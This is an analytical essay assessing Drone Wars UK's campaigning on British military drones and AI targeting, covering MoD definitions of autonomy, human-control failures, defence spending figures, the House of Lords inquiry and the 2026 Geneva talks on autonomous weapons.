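British policy in 2018 was that the country had no fully autonomous weapons and "no intention of developing them". The scope of that promise depended on how the MoD defined "autonomous". Its 2017 doctrine on unmanned aircraft reserved the term for a system that could understand "higher-level intent and direction" and choose among courses of action without depending on human oversight. A system that followed programmed rules was merely "automated". The MoD would therefore probably call a drone only automated if it searched an area, matched a vehicle to a stored signature and fired, whereas the Red Cross would call it an autonomous weapon.

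In April 2018 the House of Lords Select Committee on Artificial Intelligence called this definition "clearly out of step" with those of most other governments and asked the government to bring it into line by the end of the year. The government replied in June that the MoD had no plans to change the definition. Drone Wars UK covered this in its launch post under the heading "Sleight of hand".

The MoD's distinction has some merit, since a machine that follows fixed rules is easier to predict than one that makes its own plan, and unpredictability was the first danger Burt named. But a predictable weapon can still fire without anyone's approval, which is what people were asking about. The MoD had also once treated such weapons as fairly near. In a 2011 paper, it expected unmanned aircraft to find and attack moving targets independently, though "probably not much before 2030".

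When *Off the Leash* was published, an MoD spokesperson told The Independent that the ministry did not intend to develop weapons that worked entirely without human input. The Register's *Yikes. UK military looking into building 'fully autonomous' killer drone tech* (2018) also reported the MoD's assurance that a human would always stay in control. Read strictly, the first statement would still allow a weapon that a person launches and that then picks its own target.

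### What research funding can prove

Burt claimed that the MoD and its contractors were doing research that "would contribute to" fully autonomous killer drones. The Register went further, saying that the MoD was "actively" trying to create them. The projects support Burt's claim, but they do not show that anyone had decided to remove human control. Loughborough's work on keeping small drones steady in gusts, for example, is as useful for surveillance as for attack.

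The evidence of intent is the weakest in the report. Burt quoted Rear Admiral Paul Bennett as one of the senior officers endorsing autonomous weapons, but Bennett had said that the Royal Navy would "embrace autonomy as the future", which could just as well refer to minehunters. General Sir Richard Barrons, who had recently left Joint Forces Command, came closer to an endorsement when he predicted that the temptation to have such weapons would be "terrific" because they would be cheaper and more effective and would keep people out of danger. His prediction is plausible, but it does not establish that Britain had a policy of acquiring them.

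Still, the capability matters even if the government is sincere. Once a drone can find a target and aim at it, human approval may be the only step left, and ministers could remove that step by changing the rules of engagement, without commissioning a new weapon. This possibility is a strong argument for the annual list of research that Burt wanted, but a much weaker one for concluding that the government's denials were false.

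### When the supervisor is not in control

In its assurances, the MoD assumed that a weapon with a human supervisor is under human control. Ingvild Bode and Tom Watts challenged this assumption in *Meaning-less Human Control*, which Drone Wars UK published with the University of Southern Denmark in 2021. They studied 28 air defence systems, which became automated early because people are often too slow to stop a missile. POST, Parliament's science and technology research office, cites an estimate that 89 countries use automatic air defences.

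Bode and Watts examined cases in which these systems, or the people running them, had shot down the wrong aircraft. Their examples included Iran Air Flight 655 in 1988, a British and an American warplane in Iraq in 2003, and airliners over Ukraine in 2014 and near Tehran in 2020. They found three recurring causes. Operators did not properly understand how the system classified what it detected, they had too little time or information to assess the situation themselves, and they trusted the system's output too readily.

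The first of the 2003 shootings fits this account well. As Burt had described in *Off the Leash*, an American Patriot battery mistook an RAF Tornado for an incoming missile, and the equipment for identifying friendly aircraft failed. The battery needed human approval to fire, which the operator gave, and the Tornado's crew died.

Flight 655 is a more awkward example because the Aegis system on the USS Vincennes correctly showed an aircraft climbing and transmitting on a civilian frequency. The crew decided it was a warplane diving to attack and shot it down, killing 290 people. If they had trusted the machine more, those people might have lived. A study of failures also can't show how often supervision works. But Bode and Watts established that a human can approve an attack without exercising any real judgement, so a bare promise of human control is worth much less.

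Later in 2021 the group widened its subject to military AI in general with a briefing, *None Too Clever?*. In 2023 it used an MoD list of AI projects to argue that Britain was developing technology that would allow autonomous drones to kill. *Off the Leash* had made the same inference, and in both cases the existence of a research project did not show that Britain had decided to use its results.

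### From drones to targeting software

By September 2026, when Cole reviewed the programmes in Drone Wars UK's *UK Military Drone and AI Programmes* (2026), much of the group's concern had moved from drones themselves to the software that finds their targets. The main examples are two connected projects, Project Asgard and the Digital Targeting Web. Asgard is a British Army system that uses AI to link sensors with artillery, rockets and other weapons, so that commanders can find and strike targets faster. The Digital Targeting Web is meant to do the same across all the armed forces. Barrons, who had by then co-written the government's Strategic Defence Review, told MPs that the web would help with "ranking targets and allocating them to weapons systems", under the supervision of "clever people".

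In January 2026 the MoD named 26 companies to develop software for Asgard under a four-year agreement. They include QinetiQ and two newer firms that specialise in military AI, Anduril and Helsing. The army divides an attack into sensing, deciding and acting, and according to the tender, the work would focus on "Decide". Part of it covers computing that can run close to the battlefield when communications are poor. In 2018 Burt called moving such analysis onto the drone itself a significant step towards a drone that could identify its own targets.

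Drone Wars UK warned that faster targeting "will inevitably mean more civilian casualties". It cited an investigation by Airwars and *The Independent*, which found that the United States had acknowledged one civilian death in a series of strikes in February 2024. The US military had said that Maven, an AI project, assisted those strikes. This does not show that the software caused the death, let alone that such deaths are inevitable. The three causes given in *Meaning-less Human Control* make a better case, because people have less time to question a decision when a system speeds it up.

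The group also began a series of briefings, Killing by Code, on the companies involved. The first was Croft's *The Datafication of War*, on the American data company Palantir. It came out in May 2026; the imprint is dated May 2025, but Croft cites a contract of 30 December 2025. According to Croft, the MoD paid Palantir's British subsidiary £190 million over five financial years and then, without competition, awarded the company a contract worth up to £240 million over four years. Earlier, in the MoD's *New strategic partnership to unlock billions and boost military AI and innovation*, Palantir's chief executive, Alex Karp, had said the partnership would bring up to £750 million of investment in AI-enabled defence technology.

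These figures are the most useful part of the briefing. Croft writes at length about the politics of Palantir's leaders and even mentions the fascist grandfather of its British head, while conceding that it would be "totally wrong" to equate their views. Croft also suggests that British taxpayers are in effect helping to fund the Republican donations of Peter Thiel, the company's chairman, but the same reasoning would apply to any company's customers and its shareholders' politics.

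Drone Wars UK published its briefing *Killing By Code* with a list of 26 MoD programmes that use AI for warfighting, which it believed was the first of its kind. The list includes Asgard, the targeting web, an AI assistant for the crew of the RAF's next fighter, and Project Castle, which uses AI in cyber warfare. The MoD refused to describe three RAF programmes called Deep Thought, Omnia and Organon. The list is a good guide to where the MoD is using AI, but many entries are not weapons, and the number of programmes is little indication of how close any of them is to attacking without a human.

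### Checking the sums

Cole's September review drew on the Ministry of Defence's *The Defence Investment Plan* (2026), published on 30 June. The plan's total is sound, as the four annual budgets add up to £297.7 billion, which ministers round to £298 billion. But Cole described a rise in annual spending from £54 billion to £80 billion as "a 27% increase", which is the plan's figure for the rise after inflation. The cash increase is about 47%.

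Cole also listed £5 billion for "military drones". The minister had used the same description in the Ministry of Defence's *Defence Investment Plan oral statement*, but the plan gives "over £5bn" for autonomous systems of every kind. The priced items add up to about £4.8 billion, and several others have no price, so the total is believable.

| What the money is for | Priced items, 2026/27 to 2029/30 |
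|---|---|
| Ships, underwater craft, minehunting and seabed systems | £2.63 billion |
| Aircraft, attack drones and air-launched devices | £1.34 billion |
| Expendable systems and weapons for the Army, commandos and special forces | £0.40 billion |
| Uncrewed Systems Centre in Swindon | £0.31 billion |
| Ground vehicles | £0.15 billion |

More than half of the spending on items with a stated price is therefore for use at sea. Drone Wars UK normally uses "drone" to mean an aircraft, and by that definition the clearly identifiable spending is closer to £1.3 billion than £5 billion.

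Cole's "over £5bn for military AI systems" is harder to trace. The plan's table of spending by domain has no line for AI. The four-page summary, the Ministry of Defence's *UK Defence Investment Plan*, lists £200 million for two dedicated AI schemes and otherwise includes AI within larger programmes. Any broader total for AI would probably overlap with the £5 billion for autonomous systems, so adding the two would probably count some spending twice.

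The government's figures for the Digital Targeting Web are not clear either. In 2025 the Ministry of Defence promised more than £1 billion for it. The plan gives a figure of £1.8 billion, which Rozouvan (2026), in *UK DIP 2026*, reported as additional money. But *DefTech and the DIP*, by the technology trade body techUK, assigns the £1.8 billion to the Digital Backbone, the MoD's wider computing network, and a further £740 million to the targeting web. The plan's table combines the two under a single figure of £7.5 billion, so it does not show which account is correct.

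### What came true, and who still decides

Burt correctly predicted that the armed forces would turn to companies outside the traditional arms industry and that AI would transform the search for targets. Cooperation between machines is also moving beyond laboratory research. The plan includes £50 million for air-launched devices such as swarms of small drones, and £300 million to start a programme of jets to accompany crewed fighters, with a demonstrator due to fly by 2030. The central forecast, that drones would probably become the first truly autonomous weapons, has not come true in any publicly known British system.

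The human role varies between systems. With Protector, as with Reaper, a crew on the ground decides whether to fire. The MoD says that people decide whether to act on Asgard's recommendations. The human role is smallest with the Royal Navy's Phalanx gun, which is supervised but can select and shoot at an incoming missile by itself when there is no time for a person to react. Burt did not count Phalanx as truly autonomous because it is supervised and because it is a defensive weapon for simple surroundings. That exclusion is debatable under the plain wording of the Red Cross definition.

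The MoD requires "context-appropriate human involvement" in future weapons that identify, select and attack targets. Drone Wars UK calls this "vague to the point of meaninglessness", which is a little unfair, since it rules out having no human involvement. But it does not require a person to approve each target. The MoD now uses the disputed word "autonomous" freely, and plans to have up to 24 "armed autonomous drones" flying with the Army's Apache helicopters by 2030. Under its own 2017 definition, those would be the kind of weapon it said it had no intention of developing. The MoD presumably means something less ambitious, but it does not say in its entry for the project who will decide when the drones fire.

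## Pressing Parliament, ministers and the UN for limits

In June 2022, the MoD published a policy that promised "context-appropriate human involvement". Drone Wars UK wants binding rules instead. It has put its case to ministers and a House of Lords committee, and it belongs to a coalition that presses for a treaty at the United Nations. The MoD has become a little more open, but neither Parliament nor the UN has made a new law.

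### The 2022 policy

The Ministry of Defence issued the policy alongside its Defence AI Strategy, a plan for adopting AI throughout the armed forces. Under the strategy, no single person had overall charge of AI. Each branch was to pursue the kinds of AI it needed, while a policy unit at headquarters set the rules and a Defence AI Centre handled research and technical problems.

The companion policy, the Ministry of Defence's *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible* (2022), contains five ethical principles. They require the MoD to consider how a system affects people, keep humans responsible for what it does, make sure its users understand it, guard against bias and unintended harm, and show that it is reliable and secure. The MoD also promised to review the legality of every new weapon, and repeated that it did not intend to develop fully autonomous weapons.

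The policy counts supervision in real time as human involvement, but also control "exercised through the setting of a system's operational parameters". The MoD's example was a ship that might have to fire back at hypersonic missiles faster than a person could react, but the wording covers attack as well as defence. If a commander sent a drone to hunt for vehicles inside a chosen area for an hour, the MoD could argue that the commander had controlled it by choosing the area and the time. The drone would still be an autonomous weapon under the Red Cross definition.

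Drone Wars UK's *Fine words, Few assurances* (December 2022) called the MoD's response to the hazards of AI "conservative, unambitious, and lacking in commitment". The group suspected that the MoD would use its principles as a "get-out-of-jail-free card" whenever anyone challenged a project. It could cite the policy itself, in which the MoD wrote that it wanted to "enable – rather than constrain" the use of AI. But the principles were more than a formality, since the MoD had consulted more than 100 experts over 18 months and conceded that some weapons might prove impossible to build responsibly. The policy's greater weakness is that the MoD would decide for itself whether it had followed the principles.

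The group also argued that governments already control encryption and nuclear, biological and chemical technology without stifling research. This is a good answer to the claim that all controls hold back science, but it doesn't show that controls on military AI would work, because inspectors can find a chemical plant more easily than a change in a drone's software.

Other critics wanted to improve the strategy rather than resist it. The Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a think tank that studies extreme risks, recommended that the MoD recruit AI safety specialists, set up a panel on extreme risks from military AI, and consider when the risks of using AI would outweigh the benefits.

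### Rivals and existing law

The MoD's main argument for moving quickly is that rivals will use AI whatever Britain does. It also argues that Britain needs no new law because international humanitarian law, which governs how countries fight, already forbids attacks that fail to distinguish civilians from fighters or that cause disproportionate harm, whatever the technology. It adds that people control a weapon at many points in its life, by testing it, training its operators, setting its limits, monitoring it and investigating if something goes wrong.

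Peter Burt answered these arguments in April 2023 in evidence to the House of Lords Committee on AI in Weapon Systems. The Lords had set up the committee that January at the suggestion of Lord Clement-Jones, a Liberal Democrat peer. In *Off the Leash*, published more than four years earlier, Drone Wars UK had asked for a parliamentary investigation.

Burt, in *Written Evidence (AIW0008)*, replied that the argument about rivals could justify any new weapon, and that the MoD did not appear to have seriously considered alternatives such as reducing tensions or agreeing limits. Burt also denied that Britain knew its adversaries would use AI unethically. Cole and Wilkinson (2026), in *The United Kingdom’s Military AI Ambitions Need Guardrails* (Georgia Cole, not the group's director), report that a fully autonomous Russian drone killed three Ukrainian civilians in July 2026. These were reportedly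 the first documented civilian deaths in Ukraine from a weapon with no human involvement. They undercut Burt's denial and bear out the MoD's fears about Russia, but they also support Burt's warning that there was little time left to agree limits.

Burt argued that autonomous weapons would create situations that nobody had foreseen when states wrote the existing laws, and that powerful states deliberately stretch those laws. Burt quoted Daniel Reisner, a former head of the Israeli army's international law division, who said that "international law progresses through violations". A specific ban is harder to stretch than a general duty to be proportionate, although states could stretch a new treaty too. Burt's treaty would make it a war crime to use a weapon outside human control.

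Drone Wars UK has since pointed to an American strike on a primary school in Minab, Iran, on 28 February 2026. Its *Will UK learn the dreadful lessons of the Minab school bombing* reports that the strike killed at least 157 people, most of them children. The school was once part of a naval compound, but a wall had separated the two for at least nine years. Officials told Bloomberg anonymously that some staff at US Central Command had relied too heavily on the AI in the Maven targeting system and had expected it to flag out-of-date intelligence.

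If those officials are right, neither the law nor human approval was enough to protect the school, which weakens the MoD's case for relying on both. But it adds little to the case for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Cole and Wilkinson note that an AI algorithm reportedly identified the target. People still approved it, though, and an old target list could have led to the same mistake without any AI.

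### What Burt would ban

Burt proposed banning weapons that target people, such as sentry guns, and weapons that people cannot effectively control. The second group included weapons that nobody could explain, that set their own goals, or that worked too fast for a person to follow. It also included weapons that learn from data what a target looks like, or that might change their description of a target without human approval. Other systems, such as automated air defences, could stay in use if states, manufacturers and commanders were legally required to keep them under meaningful human control. Burt defined this as control by someone who oversees the weapon, understands how it works and knows what it will do in the situation.

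The line between the two categories is unclear. Drawing on *Meaning-less Human Control*, Burt wrote that air defences had become so fast and complex that human control over them was "increasingly meaningless". By Burt's own test of speed, at least some air defences belong on the banned list. The rule on learning from data would also apply widely, since modern image recognition generally depends on such learning. It would ban an autonomous weapon that had learned to recognise only tanks, even though such a weapon is much less dangerous to civilians than a sentry gun.

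Burt also objected to the MoD's safety standard. Like much of British industry, the MoD aims to make risks "as low as reasonably practicable", which means reducing them until the money and effort needed to reduce them further would far outweigh the benefit. Burt wanted a stricter standard for AI in weapons, which the MoD could relax once there was confidence in a system. This is sensible because the usual standard requires engineers to estimate risks, and they cannot reliably predict how a learning system will behave in untested conditions. Burt did not say what the stricter standard would require.

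Burt also argued that AI was "still too fragile and error-prone" for driverless cars, let alone weapons. This was already doubtful, since Waymo was selling driverless rides in Phoenix at the time. Driverless taxis now operate in several American cities. They are also a poor comparison for weapons in war, because a taxi company can map its streets in advance and people rarely try to fool its cars.

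Finally, Burt made five proposals for Britain itself:

- an AI Act that would also cover the armed forces;
- a regulator independent of government, because the MoD's internal regulators were less open than civilian ones and worked to lower standards;
- a public commitment to meaningful human control and to a treaty requiring it;
- tighter export controls, with no arms sales to regimes with poor human rights records;
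- a "digital Hippocratic oath" for computer scientists.

Burt cited the European Union's AI Act as a model for the first of these, but the Act exempts purely military systems, which Burt considered potentially the most harmful.

### What the Lords recommended and the government accepted

The committee published *Proceed with Caution* on 1 December 2023. The Ministry of Defence's reply, *The Government Response to the Report by the House of Lords* (2024), followed in February and reprints all 36 of the committee's conclusions and recommendations.

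| Burt's request | Lords committee | Government |
|---|---|---|
| A broad definition, covering weapons that apply force after a computer processes sensor data | Separate definitions of "fully" and "partially" autonomous weapons | Refused to adopt any definition |
| Meaningful human control at all times | Human control at every stage, especially in selecting and attacking targets | Agreed, but with control that varies by context |
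| A treaty banning weapons that target people or that people cannot control | A swift "effective international instrument" prohibiting systems that cannot comply with existing law | Existing law is enough, and talks should stay in the CCW |
| An AI Act and an independent regulator, both covering the military | Neither, but an independent committee to overhaul how the MoD buys AI, and regular independent audits | Would consider outside expertise, possibly an independent body |
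| A stricter safety standard | Standards for testing autonomous weapons | Would review its tests and update them where necessary |
| Tighter export controls | Limits on the spread of the technology needed to build autonomous weapons | Would use existing controls where appropriate |
| An oath for computer scientists | No recommendation | No response |

The committee agreed most with Burt on human control and the need for an international agreement. Even on these points, it wanted to prohibit only weapons that could not comply with existing law, while Burt wanted to ban every autonomous weapon that targets people. The committee also urged the government to fund enough research to realise the potential of autonomous weapons. Drone Wars UK recognised this and described much of the report as a "road-map" for the MoD.

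The Lords chose a definition much closer to the American one, which Watts had recommended in separate evidence, than to Burt's. Watts had co-written *Meaning-less Human Control* for Drone Wars UK, but the American definition was public, so the Lords could have found it without him.

There is little sign that Burt's evidence changed the report. The committee heard 35 witnesses and received nearly 70 written submissions, many of which must have made similar points. According to a UK Parliament transcript, one witness was a co-ordinator of the UK Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, so the committee also heard from the wider movement in person. None of the 36 conclusions and recommendations mentions Drone Wars UK. In its article on the report, the group wrote that the Lords were "echoing" its concerns, but it did not identify any passage that relied on its evidence.

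Drone Wars UK suggested that pressure from the committee "may well have been an influence" on Britain's support for a UN General Assembly resolution on autonomous weapons in November 2023. The committee's report did not come out until December, so any pressure must have come from its inquiry.

The government mostly accepted recommendations that matched its existing plans. It refused to define autonomous weapons because it thought campaigners would treat a definition as the starting point for a ban, which it called "a threat to UK Defence interests". It also feared that a ban based on a definition would cover weapons that could act autonomously even if their operators never let them. The government argued that hostile states would use a treaty to restrain Britain while ignoring it themselves. The group mocked this, inaccurately, as a claim that defining autonomous weapons would make Britain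 more vulnerable to Russia. The government's argument is a serious objection to a ban, but a weak reason not to define the weapons it has promised not to build.

The promise of human control is also less firm than it looks in the table. Drone Wars UK cites a summer 2026 *Financial Times* headline saying that the British military was looking at "allowing lethal strikes without human approval". The headline does not mean that the military has adopted this option, but the 2022 policy would not necessarily rule it out.

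### The ethics panel

The clearest gain was greater openness. The MoD had set up an AI Ethics Advisory Panel of officials and outside experts in 2021. Its members included a BAE Systems engineer; Peter Lee, the academic who had defended Reaper crews; and Richard Moyes of Article 36, the campaign group whose definition of autonomous weapons Burt had adopted. The panel had no power to make decisions, and by June 2022 it had played no part in policy on lethal autonomous weapons.

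Drone Wars UK (2023) obtained unpublished minutes of the panel's meetings under the Freedom of Information Act and reported on them that August. According to the minutes, the MoD's guidance for staff working on AI was still in draft, with "not yet a distinct sense of a clear direction". In December the Lords called on the MoD to publish the panel's minutes, membership and terms of reference, as Drone Wars UK had long urged, and the MoD agreed in its reply. The MoD kept publishing minutes for some time, and the Ministry of Defence's *Minutes of 11th EAP meeting* (2025) cover a meeting that December.

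The gain may not last. In 2026 Drone Wars UK reported that the MoD had replaced the panel with an AI Expert Advisory Group, "experts apparently being preferred to ethics". The change of name doesn't necessarily mean less scrutiny, but the MoD promised to publish the old panel's minutes, and that promise may not cover the new group.

The Lords also asked for annual figures on military AI spending, which would have partly met Burt's 2018 wish for a list of publicly funded research. The MoD replied that it could not separate the cost of AI from the rest of a programme, comparing the task to pricing the AI in a smartphone, though it was looking for a better method.

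### Stop Killer Robots and the talks in Geneva

Burt's evidence describes Drone Wars UK as a founding member of both the global Campaign to Stop Killer Robots and its British counterpart. Eight months later, in its article on the Lords report, the group called itself "a member" of the campaign. Its membership is not in doubt, but the only source for the claim that it was a founder is the group itself. The UK campaign has also lobbied ministers, and wrote to the Defence Secretary in 2020.

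At the UN, Drone Wars UK works mainly through the coalition. Before the November 2026 conference in Geneva, it urged Britain to stand up for international law, but it relied on other people's reports of the last preparatory meeting there. It has contributed research and arguments aimed at Britain, one of the governments whose position the coalition needs to change.

The talks take place under the CCW, a treaty that restricts particular weapons through separate protocols. Its 128 member states decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a proposal. According to *The Guardian*, as summarised in Bot Mutiny's *UN Autonomous Weapons Treaty Talks Collapse in Geneva* (2026), the CCW has produced no new law on weapons in 30 years.

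Britain has taken part in UN talks on autonomous weapons without wanting a treaty. In March 2023 it co-sponsored draft articles on preventing autonomous weapons that by their nature could not comply with existing law. That November it agreed that a group of government experts should draft "elements of an instrument", which might or might not be binding. In July 2025 Drone Wars UK wrote that Britain still opposed negotiations on a binding agreement.

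Many more countries favour new law than oppose it. In April 2023 Burt counted 87 states for a binding agreement, 11 against and 36 undeclared. Burt called the 87 "a majority of nations", but they were a majority only of the 134 states counted, not of the UN's 193 members. By November 2026 more than 100 states were pressing for a new law, according to *The Guardian*. The most determined opponents were Russia and the United States.

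The CCW's review conference opened in Geneva on 16 November 2026, and Russia blocked the agenda on the first day. Most states then backed a proposal to negotiate a binding protocol by 2028, and about a dozen wanted to finish within a year. Løvold (2026), in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons*, described how the proposal was weakened. By Thursday evening, delegates had put brackets around all its operative parts to show that they had not agreed on them. On Friday night, the majority gave up the promise of a protocol and offered to negotiate "an instrument" that might not be binding. At about two in the morning, the text still mentioned "prohibitions and restrictions". Russia reportedly objected to those words and to "negotiate", and by half past three both had been removed.

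The conference ended just before 5 a.m. on 21 November with a decision to "elaborate, by consensus, an instrument". Ziegler (2026), in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus*, reported that diplomats had failed to agree on a mandate to negotiate a binding ban. Løvold, who favours a treaty, blamed both Russia and the United States, but said that Russia's objections on the final night removed the last strong wording.

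Løvold concluded that states wanting legal rules would have to pursue them elsewhere. Governments had already agreed bans outside the CCW on anti-personnel landmines in 1997 and cluster munitions in 2008, without Russia or the United States. Britain joined both. A similar treaty on autonomous weapons could bind Britain even if the largest military powers stayed out.

However, such a treaty would limit Britain and leave Russia free, which is what the MoD fears. In 2024 the government said the CCW was the best place for the talks. Cole and Wilkinson report that in September 2026 the new prime minister, Andy Burnham, announced a partnership with the United States on military AI and autonomy. Britain would find it harder to sign a ban that its main partner rejects.
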